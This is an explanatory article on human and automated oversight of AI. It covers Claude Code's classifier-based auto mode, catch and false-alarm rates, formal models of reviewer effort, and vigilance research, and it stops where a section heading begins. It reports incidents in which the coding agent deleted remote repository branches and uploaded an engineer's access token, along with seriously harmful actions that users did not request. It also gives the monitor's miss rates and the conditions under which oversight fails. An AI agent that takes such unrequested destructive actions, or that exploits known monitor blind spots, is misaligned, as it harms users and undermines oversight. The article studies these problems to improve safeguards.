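# Is oversight shared between people and AI weakest when review is only partly automated?

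## How review is divided between people and machines, and what "weakest" could mean

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge such oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. People now share much of this work with automated monitors, which are software or AI models that inspect cases such as posts, medical scans or computer commands and pass, block or flag them. A human reviewer then looks at some of the cases, or at all of them with the monitor's opinion on the screen. Partial automation means any arrangement in which monitors and human reviewers each do part of the review.

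A person and an automated monitor sharing a check may catch less than either would alone, because the monitor misses some cases and the person, trusting the monitor, stops looking for them. Researchers on industrial control, aviation and driving have argued about versions of this claim since the 1980s. Whether the evidence supports it depends a good deal on how the work is divided and on what "weaker" means.

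### One pipeline, run five ways

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent that writes software by running commands on a developer's computer. Most of these commands are routine, but a few do damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's incident log. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

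When people review alone, the agent halts before each command and the developer approves or rejects it. A monitor reviewing alone is a classifier (here a second AI model told which actions to block) that decides without any person seeing the command. Claude Code comes close to this when it runs without a user interface. Because there is nobody to ask, the software ends the process after repeated blocks.

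Under advice, the AI assesses a case and the human decides. The classifier would label a command dangerous or safe, and the developer would read the label and choose. Gaube and colleagues describe the same arrangement in radiology, where a tool highlights suspect regions of a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding, and the clinician makes the diagnosis.

Under routing, the AI decides some cases alone and sends the rest to people. Claude Code's "auto mode" is mostly routing. It automatically allows edits inside the project folder and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. The classifier examines the rest. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and asks the developer to decide. This handoff from monitor to person is called escalation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues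 (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a tidier version, in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. The machine's answer stands if it is the only one in the set, and a person picks if there are several.

Under supervision, the machine acts while a person watches and can step in. For example, a developer lets an agent's commands run as it issues them and stays ready to stop it. A person overseeing a fleet of driverless cars has much the same job.

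The reviewer can correct different mistakes in each arrangement. An adviser's mistakes all reach the person who decides. In routing, a dangerous command that the monitor wrongly passes never reaches a person, so even an attentive reviewer cannot catch it. A supervisor can in principle see everything, but has to notice the problem before the damage is done. Sterz and colleagues point out that watching a fleet of cars may be too dull for a normal person to stay focused.

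In practice, these categories overlap. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips prompts. Much of what looks like review by people alone is already partly automated, with a crude list of exemptions as the monitor.

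### Why "level of automation" is more than one scale

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level from manual to automatic. This influential distinction is a reason for caution about placing these arrangements on a single line from manual to automatic and asking where on it things go wrong. Later researchers use "degree of automation" for how much of a task, and how late a stage of it, the machine performs.

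Automated review can vary separately in at least three ways: the share of cases the monitor settles without a person, the stage it reaches, and its reliability. The share might be half of all commands or nearly all of them. The monitor may only highlight a suspicious file path, or it may recommend a verdict or block the command itself. Its reliability can change while the share and stage stay the same. Anthropic's classifier first runs a fast filter, which on its own missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a test set and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands. Adding a slower second check on whatever the filter flags cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The test set held only 52 real dangerous actions, so the miss figures are rough. If an experiment compares "low", "medium" and "high" automation while share, stage and reliability all change together, we can't tell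 which of them caused a dip in oversight at the medium level.

Review in practice can also differ from review as designed. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, classify driving by who is steering, who is controlling speed and whether the driver is watching the road. Two people in identical cars can therefore be in different states if only one of them is watching. Similarly, a developer who approves every prompt unread is doing manual review in name only. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that inspecting commands competes with the task the developer is trying to finish. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts and takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking. It may well be, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Telling the two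 apart requires planting bad cases and counting how many the reviewer stops.

### Catch rates, false alarms and lapses of attention

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of truly bad cases that a reviewer or a whole review arrangement stops. The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, a catch rate of 89%.

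The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a reviewer or monitor wrongly flags or blocks. The 0.4% figure above is a false alarm rate, meaning that the full classifier blocked about four of every thousand ordinary commands. The catch rate and the false alarm rate are each nearly useless alone, since a monitor that blocked every command would have a perfect catch rate.

Prevalence is the share of bad cases among those a reviewer sees. A monitor raises it among the cases it flags and lowers it among the cases it passes. Suppose ten of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and a monitor catches 83% of them and wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. It flags about eight dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones, so a reviewer who sees only flagged commands finds that roughly one in six is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before monitoring. A reviewer who sees only the commands the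 monitor passed will find fewer than two dangerous ones among about 9,950.

Two weaknesses of attention recur in the research on such jobs, and laboratory studies have documented both. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to treat the lack of a warning as approval, instead of checking for oneself. Examples include a developer who approves a deletion because the classifier didn't flag it and a radiologist who skips the part of a scan that the software left unmarked. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer one keeps watch. For example, a guard watching security screens spots most intruders in the first half hour and fewer in the third hour.

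Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which resembles a vigilance decrement. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session. Time in the session was also measured in prompts rather than minutes, and habitual clicking would produce the same drop as tiredness.

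### Worse than what?

Suppose a single score captures performance, say the share of cases judged correctly. Let *H* be the score of people alone, *M* the score of the monitor alone and *C* the score of the mixed arrangement. Two claims are easy to confuse:

- Worse than the better part: *C* < max(*H*, *M*). The mixture loses to whichever of the two would have done best alone.
- Worse than both parts: *C* < min(*H*, *M*). The mixture loses to people alone and also to the monitor alone.

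*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites an experiment showing that people advised by an AI can be less accurate than the AI alone yet much more accurate than unaided people. Participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In an experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, participants classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, so the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Someone who cared only about accuracy would leave the hotel reviews to the AI, have people classify the birds with its advice, and use unaided people for neither task.

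Even specialists mix up the two claims. Vaccaro and colleagues use "augmentation" for a combination that beats the human alone and "synergy" for one that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. But in their discussion they write that combinations "performed worse than either the human alone or the AI alone". Read literally, that is the stronger claim, that combinations did worse than both. Their own results contradict it, because on average the combinations they studied outperformed people working alone.

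Another version of the worry compares designs across the whole range of automation and places the weakest oversight somewhere in the middle. Lu and colleagues report the argument that intermediate levels of driving automation, where the driver must monitor a car that mostly drives itself, may be the most hazardous because people cannot stay vigilant for long. De Gruyter's *Automated Vehicles*, an article co-written by the engineer Frank Flemisch, calls this region the "unsafe valley of automation". A car is at the edge of this valley when it is partly automated and the driver believes it needs little or no attention. The article offers the valley as an analogy with "clear hints" in its favour and does not plot a measured curve.

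Lu and colleagues compare this idea with a rival, the lumberjack hypothesis, named for the saying that taller trees fall harder. It holds that the side effects of automation, such as poor performance when the machine fails, grow as the degree of automation increases. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments supported it. The hypothesis predicts that these effects worsen steadily rather than peaking at partial automation. Both ideas can be true because they concern different outcomes. The lumberjack hypothesis is about what happens once the automation has failed, while overall safety also depends on how often it fails. A very reliable system whose rare failures people handle badly could still be safer overall than a mediocre one.

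### What data would settle it

Both comparisons need *H*, *M* and *C* for the same task on comparable cases. An MIT Sloan article on the work of Vaccaro and colleagues points to randomised experiments that cover all three, but these are scarce. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences between two conditions) from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The other 91% can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI. Anthropic's tester study measured people alone and the classifier alone, but no group of testers saw the classifier's verdict and then decided, so the study cannot show how a combination would have performed.

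The claim that oversight is weakest in the middle of the range requires more evidence. If the range runs from people alone to the monitor alone, one mixed design that scores below both ends is enough to prove that the lowest point lies somewhere between them. To locate that point, researchers need several designs that differ in only one respect. Whichever claim is being tested, a mixture that catches more bad cases but raises more false alarms can't be called better or worse until someone decides how to weigh the two kinds of error.

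Records of real failures also have a denominator problem. Suppose 900 of 1,000 review pipelines are mixed, and 2% of the mixed ones and 4% of the others fail badly in a year. The records would list 18 failures in mixed pipelines and four in the others. Mixed pipelines would account for more than four fifths of the failures even though their failure rate is half that of the others. Nobody could work out these rates from a list of incidents, however long, without also counting the pipelines that did not fail.

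Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. If the systems flagged a larger share of auto mode sessions than of manual ones, the gap across all sessions would be narrower and could in principle reverse. Users may also choose different modes for different kinds of work, which could affect the comparison.

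A lower failure rate does not guarantee fewer failures. If an arrangement halves the failures per command but lets an agent run three times as many commands, total failures rise by 50%. Anthropic recommends auto mode partly because the agent can work longer without interruption, so such an increase is plausible. The rate per case is usually the right figure for a firm choosing between designs, but a regulator worried about total harm also has to consider the number of failures.

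### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Legislators have begun to require human oversight of some AI systems. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar control. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

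These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I.

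Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't require anyone to compare the overseen system with the same system without oversight. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers see a fault in an algorithm and add a human to fix it. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Whether the human fixes the fault depends on what share of errors the human and the algorithm each catch, and on whether they miss the same cases.

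## What formal models predict

Formal models can show the conditions under which people and AI reviewing together would do worse than either alone, but they cannot measure how attentive reviewers are. The simplest model leaves out psychology and covers only how two verdicts are combined into one decision.

### Two rules for combining verdicts

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 cases are bad. The monitor alone catches 90 of the bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A human who reads everything catches 80 and wrongly flags 2%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that a bad case the monitor misses is no harder for the human than any other bad case.

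If a human must confirm each of the monitor's flags before anything is blocked, a bad case is stopped only if both catch it, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. If either of them can block a case alone, a bad case gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time.

| Arrangement | Bad cases caught (of 100) | Harmless cases blocked (of 99,900) | Cases judged correctly |
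|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 4,995 | 95.0% |
| Human alone | 80 | 1,998 | 98.0% |
| Human must confirm each flag | 72 | 100 | 99.9% |
| Either can block | 98 | 6,893 | 93.1% |

The confirmation rule catches a smaller share of bad cases than either the human or the AI alone, but of the four options it judges the largest share of all cases correctly. The either-can-block rule judges a smaller share correctly than either the human or the AI alone. If one missed bad case does less harm than about 237 wrongful blocks, the confirmation rule does the least total harm. Between about 237 and 272 wrongful blocks, the human alone does the least, and above about 272, the either-can-block rule does.

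The two rules also need very different amounts of labour. Under confirmation, the human reads the 5,085 flagged cases. If either can block, the human reads the 94,915 cases that the monitor passed to find ten bad ones. A firm that buys a monitor to save labour will therefore be inclined to choose confirmation, the rule with the lower catch rate.

A monitor that catches 90 of 100 bad cases does worse when a human must confirm its flags before anything is blocked, unless the human's attention is perfect. With a reviewer who catches half of the bad cases, the pair stops 45, and with one who catches a tenth, it stops nine. If either the human or the monitor can block a case, the pair stops 95 and 91 with the same two reviewers, and never fewer than 90 however inattentive the reviewer is. In Anthropic's tester study, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%.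 At those rates, requiring confirmation would have stopped about 12% of the commands, and letting either one block would have stopped about 90%. These estimates assume the testers would have been just as careless with a command that came with a warning, which is doubtful.

The outcome also depends on what inattentive reviewers do. If they uphold every flag without reading it, the result is the same as using the monitor alone, including its false alarms, while dismissing every flag unread is equivalent to having no review.

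Letting either the human or the monitor block a case also carries some risk. Suppose an attentive human working alone would catch 80% of bad cases, and the monitor catches 60%. If the human relaxes because the monitor is there, and catches fewer than half of the cases it misses, the pair catches less than 80% and does worse than the attentive human alone. The pair's catch rate can't fall below the monitor's, however, because everything the monitor catches is still blocked.

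### When both miss the same cases

Assuming independence is generous, because a well-disguised command is likely to fool both the classifier and the developer. If the human misses all ten of the cases that the monitor misses, plus ten others, then letting either block catches only 90 of 100, and the human adds only false alarms. Requiring confirmation then catches 80, compared with 72 under independence. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between their misses, the figures are about 94 and 76. The two catches always add up to 170 in this example, so more overlap lowers the first figure by as much as it raises the second.

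*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some private information and receives an AI's recommendation. One of the main factors in the model is the value of what the AI adds to what the person already knows. An accurate AI may add very little if it has read the same file as the reviewer.

A monitor's score can even do harm if the reviewer forgets that it partly reflects evidence they have already seen, an error known as correlation neglect. Suppose there is one bad case for every ten harmless ones, and a warning sign is four times as common in bad cases as in harmless ones. The odds that a case with the sign is bad are 4 to 10, or 29%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a human or a monitor judging alone should pass the case. But suppose the monitor raises its risk score because of the sign, and the human, who has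 also noticed the sign, treats the score as new evidence. The human now puts the odds at 16 to 10, or 62%, and blocks the case. That decision is wrong 71% of the time, so the pair does worse than either would alone, even if the human makes a full effort.

In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring of Purdue University, who has studied radiologists working with AI, calls the same error double-counting. He argues that a team can therefore do better with a slightly weaker AI trained on information the human does not have.

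### Where to set the alarm

In practice, a monitor scores how suspicious each case is, and its catch rate depends on the score someone chooses as the threshold for an alarm. Signal detection theory models the scores of harmless and bad cases as two overlapping bell curves. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms. The distance between the curves determines how few false alarms are possible at a given catch rate.

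Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to cockpits, power plants and automated factories, where a person examines the data after an alarm sounds. They modelled the alarm and the person as two noisy channels with partly correlated noise. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best detection and false alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold was not the best for the alarm and the person together, because overall performance depended heavily on how the person responded to alarms.

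The earlier monitor example shows why. Suppose the reviewer can properly examine only 2,000 flags, catches 80% of the bad cases among them, and lets any flags beyond that number through at random.

| Monitor's false alarm rate | Bad cases flagged | Total flags | Caught, reviewer limited to 2,000 flags | Caught, reviewer with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 10,085 | 15 | 76 |
| 5% | 90 | 5,085 | 28 | 72 |
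| 2% | 81 | 2,079 | 62 | 65 |
| 1% | 73 | 1,072 | 58 | 58 |

A busy reviewer and the monitor together catch more than twice as many bad cases when the monitor misses 19 rather than ten. If the reviewer has unlimited time, the best of the four settings is the one that flags cases most readily.

Designers tend to make alarms too sensitive, since they usually consider a miss worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite Sorkin and Woods for the point that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. Otherwise people stop heeding the alarm, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect. The problem is worse when the events are rare. In one example with a 5% false alarm rate, 98% of the alarms are false.

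At that setting, a flag multiplies the odds that a case is bad by 18 (90% divided by 5%), and the absence of a flag divides them by about ten. A reviewer should therefore need much less evidence to block a flagged case than an unflagged one. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes a model from the 1980s in which people move their threshold in the right direction after each verdict but not far enough, so they still require too much evidence to block a flagged case and too little to block an unflagged one.

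Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments suggest that the cry-wolf argument doesn't apply everywhere. Student pilots flew a simulated course while an imperfect alert warned them of nearby aircraft. When the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less, but they judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. However, about half of the aircraft in those experiments were real conflicts, far more than one in 1,000.

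### A better AI and a lazier reviewer

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* treats the reviewer's attention as a choice, rather than a number fixed from outside as in the models so far. A recruiter must accept or reject a candidate who is either good or bad. An AI gives the candidate a score between 0 and 1, which tends to be high for good candidates and low for bad ones. The score is pure noise when the AI's precision, *a*, is 1, and approaches certainty as *a* grows. The recruiter then either follows the score or investigates, which always reveals the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, and the effort of investigating subtracts *c*, which is less than a half.

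Suppose half of the candidates are good. After a score *s*, the odds that the candidate is good are (s / (1 − s))^(a − 1). The recruiter investigates only if the chance of being wrong without doing so is greater than *c*. There is therefore a cutoff *x* below which the recruiter rejects without looking, and a matching cutoff 1 − *x* above which the recruiter accepts without looking. At the lower cutoff, the odds that the candidate is good are exactly *c* to 1 − *c*:

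(x / (1 − x))^(a − 1) = c / (1 − c)

A good candidate scores below *x* with probability x^a, and a bad one scores above 1 − *x* with the same probability. The pair errs only in these two cases, so its error rate is x^a. An AI deciding alone would accept every candidate scoring above 0.5 and err with probability 0.5^a.

The table uses an effort cost of 0.2. At *a* = 2, for example, *x* is 0.2 and the pair errs 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The last column changes one assumption, so that investigation is right only 90% of the time.

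| Precision *a* | AI alone errs | Candidates investigated | Pair errs, perfect investigation | Pair errs, 90% accurate investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 35.4% | 90% | 1.4% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6% | 1.2% | 2.1% |

In Dell'Acqua's theorem, the joint accuracy of a recruiter and an AI is U-shaped in the AI's precision. The pair makes no mistakes at either extreme, because the recruiter investigates everyone when the AI is useless and has no need to investigate anyone when it is flawless. In between, the recruiter trusts some scores that turn out to be wrong. For an effort cost of 0.2, accuracy is lowest at a precision of about 2.35, where the pair errs 4.4% of the time.

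The pair still beats the AI alone in every row because the cutoff *x* is always below a half. A human working alone would make no mistakes in this model, so the pair does worse than the human alone.

The recruiter is acting sensibly, because the total loss per candidate, counting both effort and mistakes, falls steadily as the AI improves, from 0.20 at *a* = 1 to 0.16 at 2, 0.09 at 3 and 0.02 at 5. The dip in accuracy is a problem for an employer, or a member of the public, who suffers from the mistakes but doesn't put in the effort.

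Dell'Acqua points out that perfect investigation is a simplification and that without it the curve would be J-shaped. The last column of the table shows this shape, with performance dipping and then ending higher than it started. The unaided human errs 10% of the time, a mediocre AI raises the error rate to nearly 14% at worst, and by *a* = 3 the pair errs less often than the unaided human.

A second theorem in the paper, that distrust of algorithms always improves joint decisions, depends more heavily on the simplification. A recruiter who underrates the AI investigates more, and in the model investigation is infallible. If investigation is only 90% accurate, a recruiter who distrusts an AI of precision 5 and investigates everyone errs 10% of the time, while the AI alone would err 3.1% of the time.

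The U also depends on how common bad cases are, because its left-hand end exists only if an unaided person would investigate. When one case in 1,000 is bad and both kinds of error carry the same penalty, a person with an effort cost of 0.2 would pass everything. Even a poor monitor would then reduce errors by flagging a few cases worth checking. The U returns only if the reviewer's penalty is much larger for a miss than for a false alarm.

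### Overrating the AI

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who may be wrong about how good the AI is, unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiter, who knows exactly. A worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends time checking and correcting the result. Less checking per project leaves time for more projects. The outcome is the number of successful projects, so speed matters as well as accuracy.

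Suppose each set-up takes one hour, *t* hours of checking fix a failed attempt with probability 1 − e^(−t), and the worker has 1,000 hours. Without AI, the worker does best by checking each project for about 69 minutes, which yields 318 successes. With an AI that succeeds on 22% of projects by itself, a worker who knows this rate cuts checking to about 46 minutes per project and gets 361 successes. But suppose the worker thinks AI improves with scale three times as fast as it does, and so believes that the AI succeeds 53% of the time. Checking then seems not to be worth the time, so the worker skips it, completes 1,000 projects and gets 221 successes, about 30% fewer than without AI.

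The problem goes away as the AI gets larger. Once the AI actually succeeds half the time, skipping the check is the right decision and output reaches 500. Qi and Wang prove that whenever workers overrate the AI by more than some threshold, output falls below the human-only level at some intermediate scale. This dip does not occur when workers' beliefs are accurate. When workers underrate the AI, output still rises with scale, but more slowly. They add that experience may not correct overrating, because people often learn whether an AI was right only when they followed it.

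Even when the worker trusts the AI too much, the pair doesn't do worse than both the worker alone and the AI alone. An overtrusting worker spends less than the ideal amount of time checking, but output rises with checking time up to that ideal, so at worst the pair does as well as the AI would unchecked.

Accurate beliefs do not always protect against a dip, as Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) show in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*. In their model the AI either helps or fails, and making it more helpful when it works, without making it fail less often, can lower expected output. People put in less effort because they expect help, and under some production functions the lost effort outweighs the gain. The apparent conflict with Qi and Wang arises because the models treat effort differently. Qi and Wang's worker cares only about the number of successes, so accurate information can't hurt.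 In the model of Aouad and colleagues, as in Dell'Acqua's, workers dislike effort and will give up some output to avoid it.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) states the same point as a decision rule. A person will accept an AI's answer, even when their own would be more accurate, if the gain in accuracy is too small to be worth the effort of working the answer out.

Small differences between reviewers can have large effects. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how often to hand tasks to an AI and how hard to check the results. Because the worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks handed over, the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. A slight change in the ability to spot errors can therefore move a worker from doing the tasks personally to passing on unchecked AI output. In the paper's worked example,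 the worker succeeds on 75% of tasks and the AI on 65%. A worker who delegates everything and checks nothing falls to 65%, while one who delegates everything and spots every AI error would reach 91%, higher than either the worker or the AI alone. An average over a whole workforce could hide the difference between these workers.

### What it costs to keep people checking

If reviewers slacken because they gain too little from checking, an employer could pay them more to check. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School identified a problem with this, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their argument, when an AI rarely errs, nearly all checking is wasted effort from the reviewer's point of view, so the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises steeply as the AI improves. A rational firm may then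 give up on checking and accept occasional failures, hold back from using advanced AI, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans found in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an organisation that wants effort from its staff may invest less in the reliability of its AI.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The AI has error rate *p*. A reviewer who exerts effort *e* catches a share of the AI's errors but finds the effort burdensome. The employer can't see this effort and pays according to whether the final output is correct. For example, suppose the share caught equals *e* and the burden of the effort is equivalent to losing e²/2 dollars per task.

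If the employer pays a bonus *R* for each correct output, each extra unit of effort raises the reviewer's expected bonus by *R* × *p*, because effort only matters when the AI is wrong. The reviewer increases effort until this gain equals the extra cost, *e*, so sustaining effort *e* takes a bonus of *e*/*p*. To have 80% of errors caught, the employer must pay $8 per correct output when the AI errs on 10% of tasks, $80 when it errs on 1% and $800 when it errs on 0.1%. The effort costs the reviewer 32 cents each time.

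Meanwhile, there are fewer errors to catch. At a 10% error rate, these bonuses are worth paying if an uncaught error does more than about $100 of damage, but at a 1% error rate the threshold is about $10,000.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme linear in accuracy, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. Under non-linear schemes, such as paying only for an unbroken run of correct answers, a risk-neutral reviewer's expected pay must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*. This bound is much weaker, because when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* grows a hundredfold and its logarithm only threefold. The theorem does not establish how cheap a good non-linear scheme could be in practice.

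Both results also assume that pay can never be negative. If employers could fine reviewers, then at a 1% error rate a wage of 48 cents and a fine of $80 per wrong output would produce the same effort at an average cost of 32 cents per task. Few people would take a job in which one slip costs more than 160 tasks' wages, so the assumption is reasonable, but both results depend heavily on it. The theorem also applies only when pay depends on accuracy while the AI behaves normally. Yin and colleagues avoid this limit by planting tasks on which the AI is deliberately wrong.

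Most employers don't raise the bonus every time the software improves. If the bonus in the same example stays at $8 and the AI errs 10% of the time, reviewers catch 80% of the errors and 2% of outputs are wrong. If the AI improves to a 5% error rate, reviewers halve their effort and 3% of outputs are wrong. At a 1% error rate they barely check, but the AI makes so few errors that only 0.9% of outputs are wrong. The share of wrong outputs is highest when the AI's error rate is 6.25%. A fixed bonus therefore produces the same shape as Dell'Acqua's theorem. Again, the reviewer and the AI together never do worse than the AI alone, because in this model checking can only remove errors.

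### Which models have a low point in the middle

Other models suggest the opposite. In one from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), accuracy is highest at an intermediate level of reliance on AI. Workers follow the AI when their own confidence is below a cutoff and otherwise trust themselves. Suppose a worker's chance of being right is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across cases, and the AI is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. Working alone, the worker is right 75% of the time. A worker who follows the AI whenever their own chance is below 80% is right 84% of the time, which is better than the worker or the AI alone. The gain depends on workers knowing which cases they find hard and acting on that knowledge.

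| Model | What varies | Low point in the middle? | Can the pair be worse than both parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human confirms flags | Human attention | No | Yes, on catch rate |
| Either can block | Human attention | No | Not on catch rate; yes on share of cases correct |
| Double-counted evidence | Overlap in information | Not addressed | Yes |
| Dell’Acqua | AI precision | Yes | No |
| Qi and Wang, AI overrated | AI scale | Yes | No |
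| Fixed bonus, from Yin and colleagues | AI error rate | Yes | No |
| *Barriers to AI Adoption* | Reliance on AI | No, a high point | No |

No model in the table has both a low point at partial automation and a human-AI pair that does worse than either the human or the AI alone. The low points come from reviewers who save effort or trust the AI too much, and at worst these reviewers let the AI's mistakes through. The pair does worse than the AI alone only if the human overturns correct decisions, for example by dismissing true flags or counting the same evidence twice.

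The dips also occur as the AI gets better, which is different from giving it a larger share of the work. In Dell'Acqua's model the two go together, because recruiters investigate fewer candidates as precision rises. If an employer could make recruiters investigate a fixed 60% of candidates, starting with the least certain, errors would fall with every improvement in the AI. The models therefore predict dips when reviewers decide for themselves how much to check, and give much less reason to expect them when someone else sets the amount and can enforce it.

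## Laboratory studies of people watching over machines

Formal models of review depend on an assumption about how attentive the reviewer is. Psychologists have measured attention in monitoring jobs since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one jump in six in the first half hour and more than one in four after that. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, appears even when no machine shares the work, and an automated monitor that leaves a person with nothing to do but watch creates the conditions for it.

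It is less clear how far this carries over to review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that in vigilance experiments the signal soon disappears, while a medical scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A command waiting for approval also stays on the screen, so reviewers whose minds wander for a few seconds can look again, and brief lapses should matter less.

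### Rare targets

People also miss rare targets that stay in view. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later experiments in which trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards showed it.

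Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the cases were cancers. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the later session.

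In real review, the targets often appear far less than 1% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may exist because players had seldom seen the rarest items, but a human reviewer watching for an unusual kind of attack will also have seldom seen one.

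When targets are rare, people mostly demand more evidence before reporting one, with little change in how well they can tell targets from harmless items. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier meta-analysis for this finding in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They also describe a leading account in which people give up searching sooner when targets are rare. Demanding more evidence when bad cases are rare is the right policy if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. It is a problem when a miss does far more harm, as with a tumour or a deleted database.

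Habit may explain part of the effect. People who have answered "nothing there" a hundred times tend to give that answer again too quickly. In one version of the task, they caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

The low-prevalence effect can also depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards, blood cells and face matching in which it appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Being told repeatedly that nothing was there seems to teach people to expect nothing. In some simpler sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reversed, and people began to count milder examples as targets once the clear ones became scarce. A content moderator who never hears about missed posts may therefore be less prone to the effect than Wolfe's volunteers. But the hospital result is a reason not to rely on this, because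 radiologists don't learn the truth about each scan as they read it.

Problems are more common among the cases an automated monitor flags, and rarer among those it passes, than among all cases. People tend to miss problems more often when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so they should be better at confirming flags than at reviewing everything themselves, and worse at searching the cases the monitor passed, even if they don't trust the monitor.

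### When the aid stays silent

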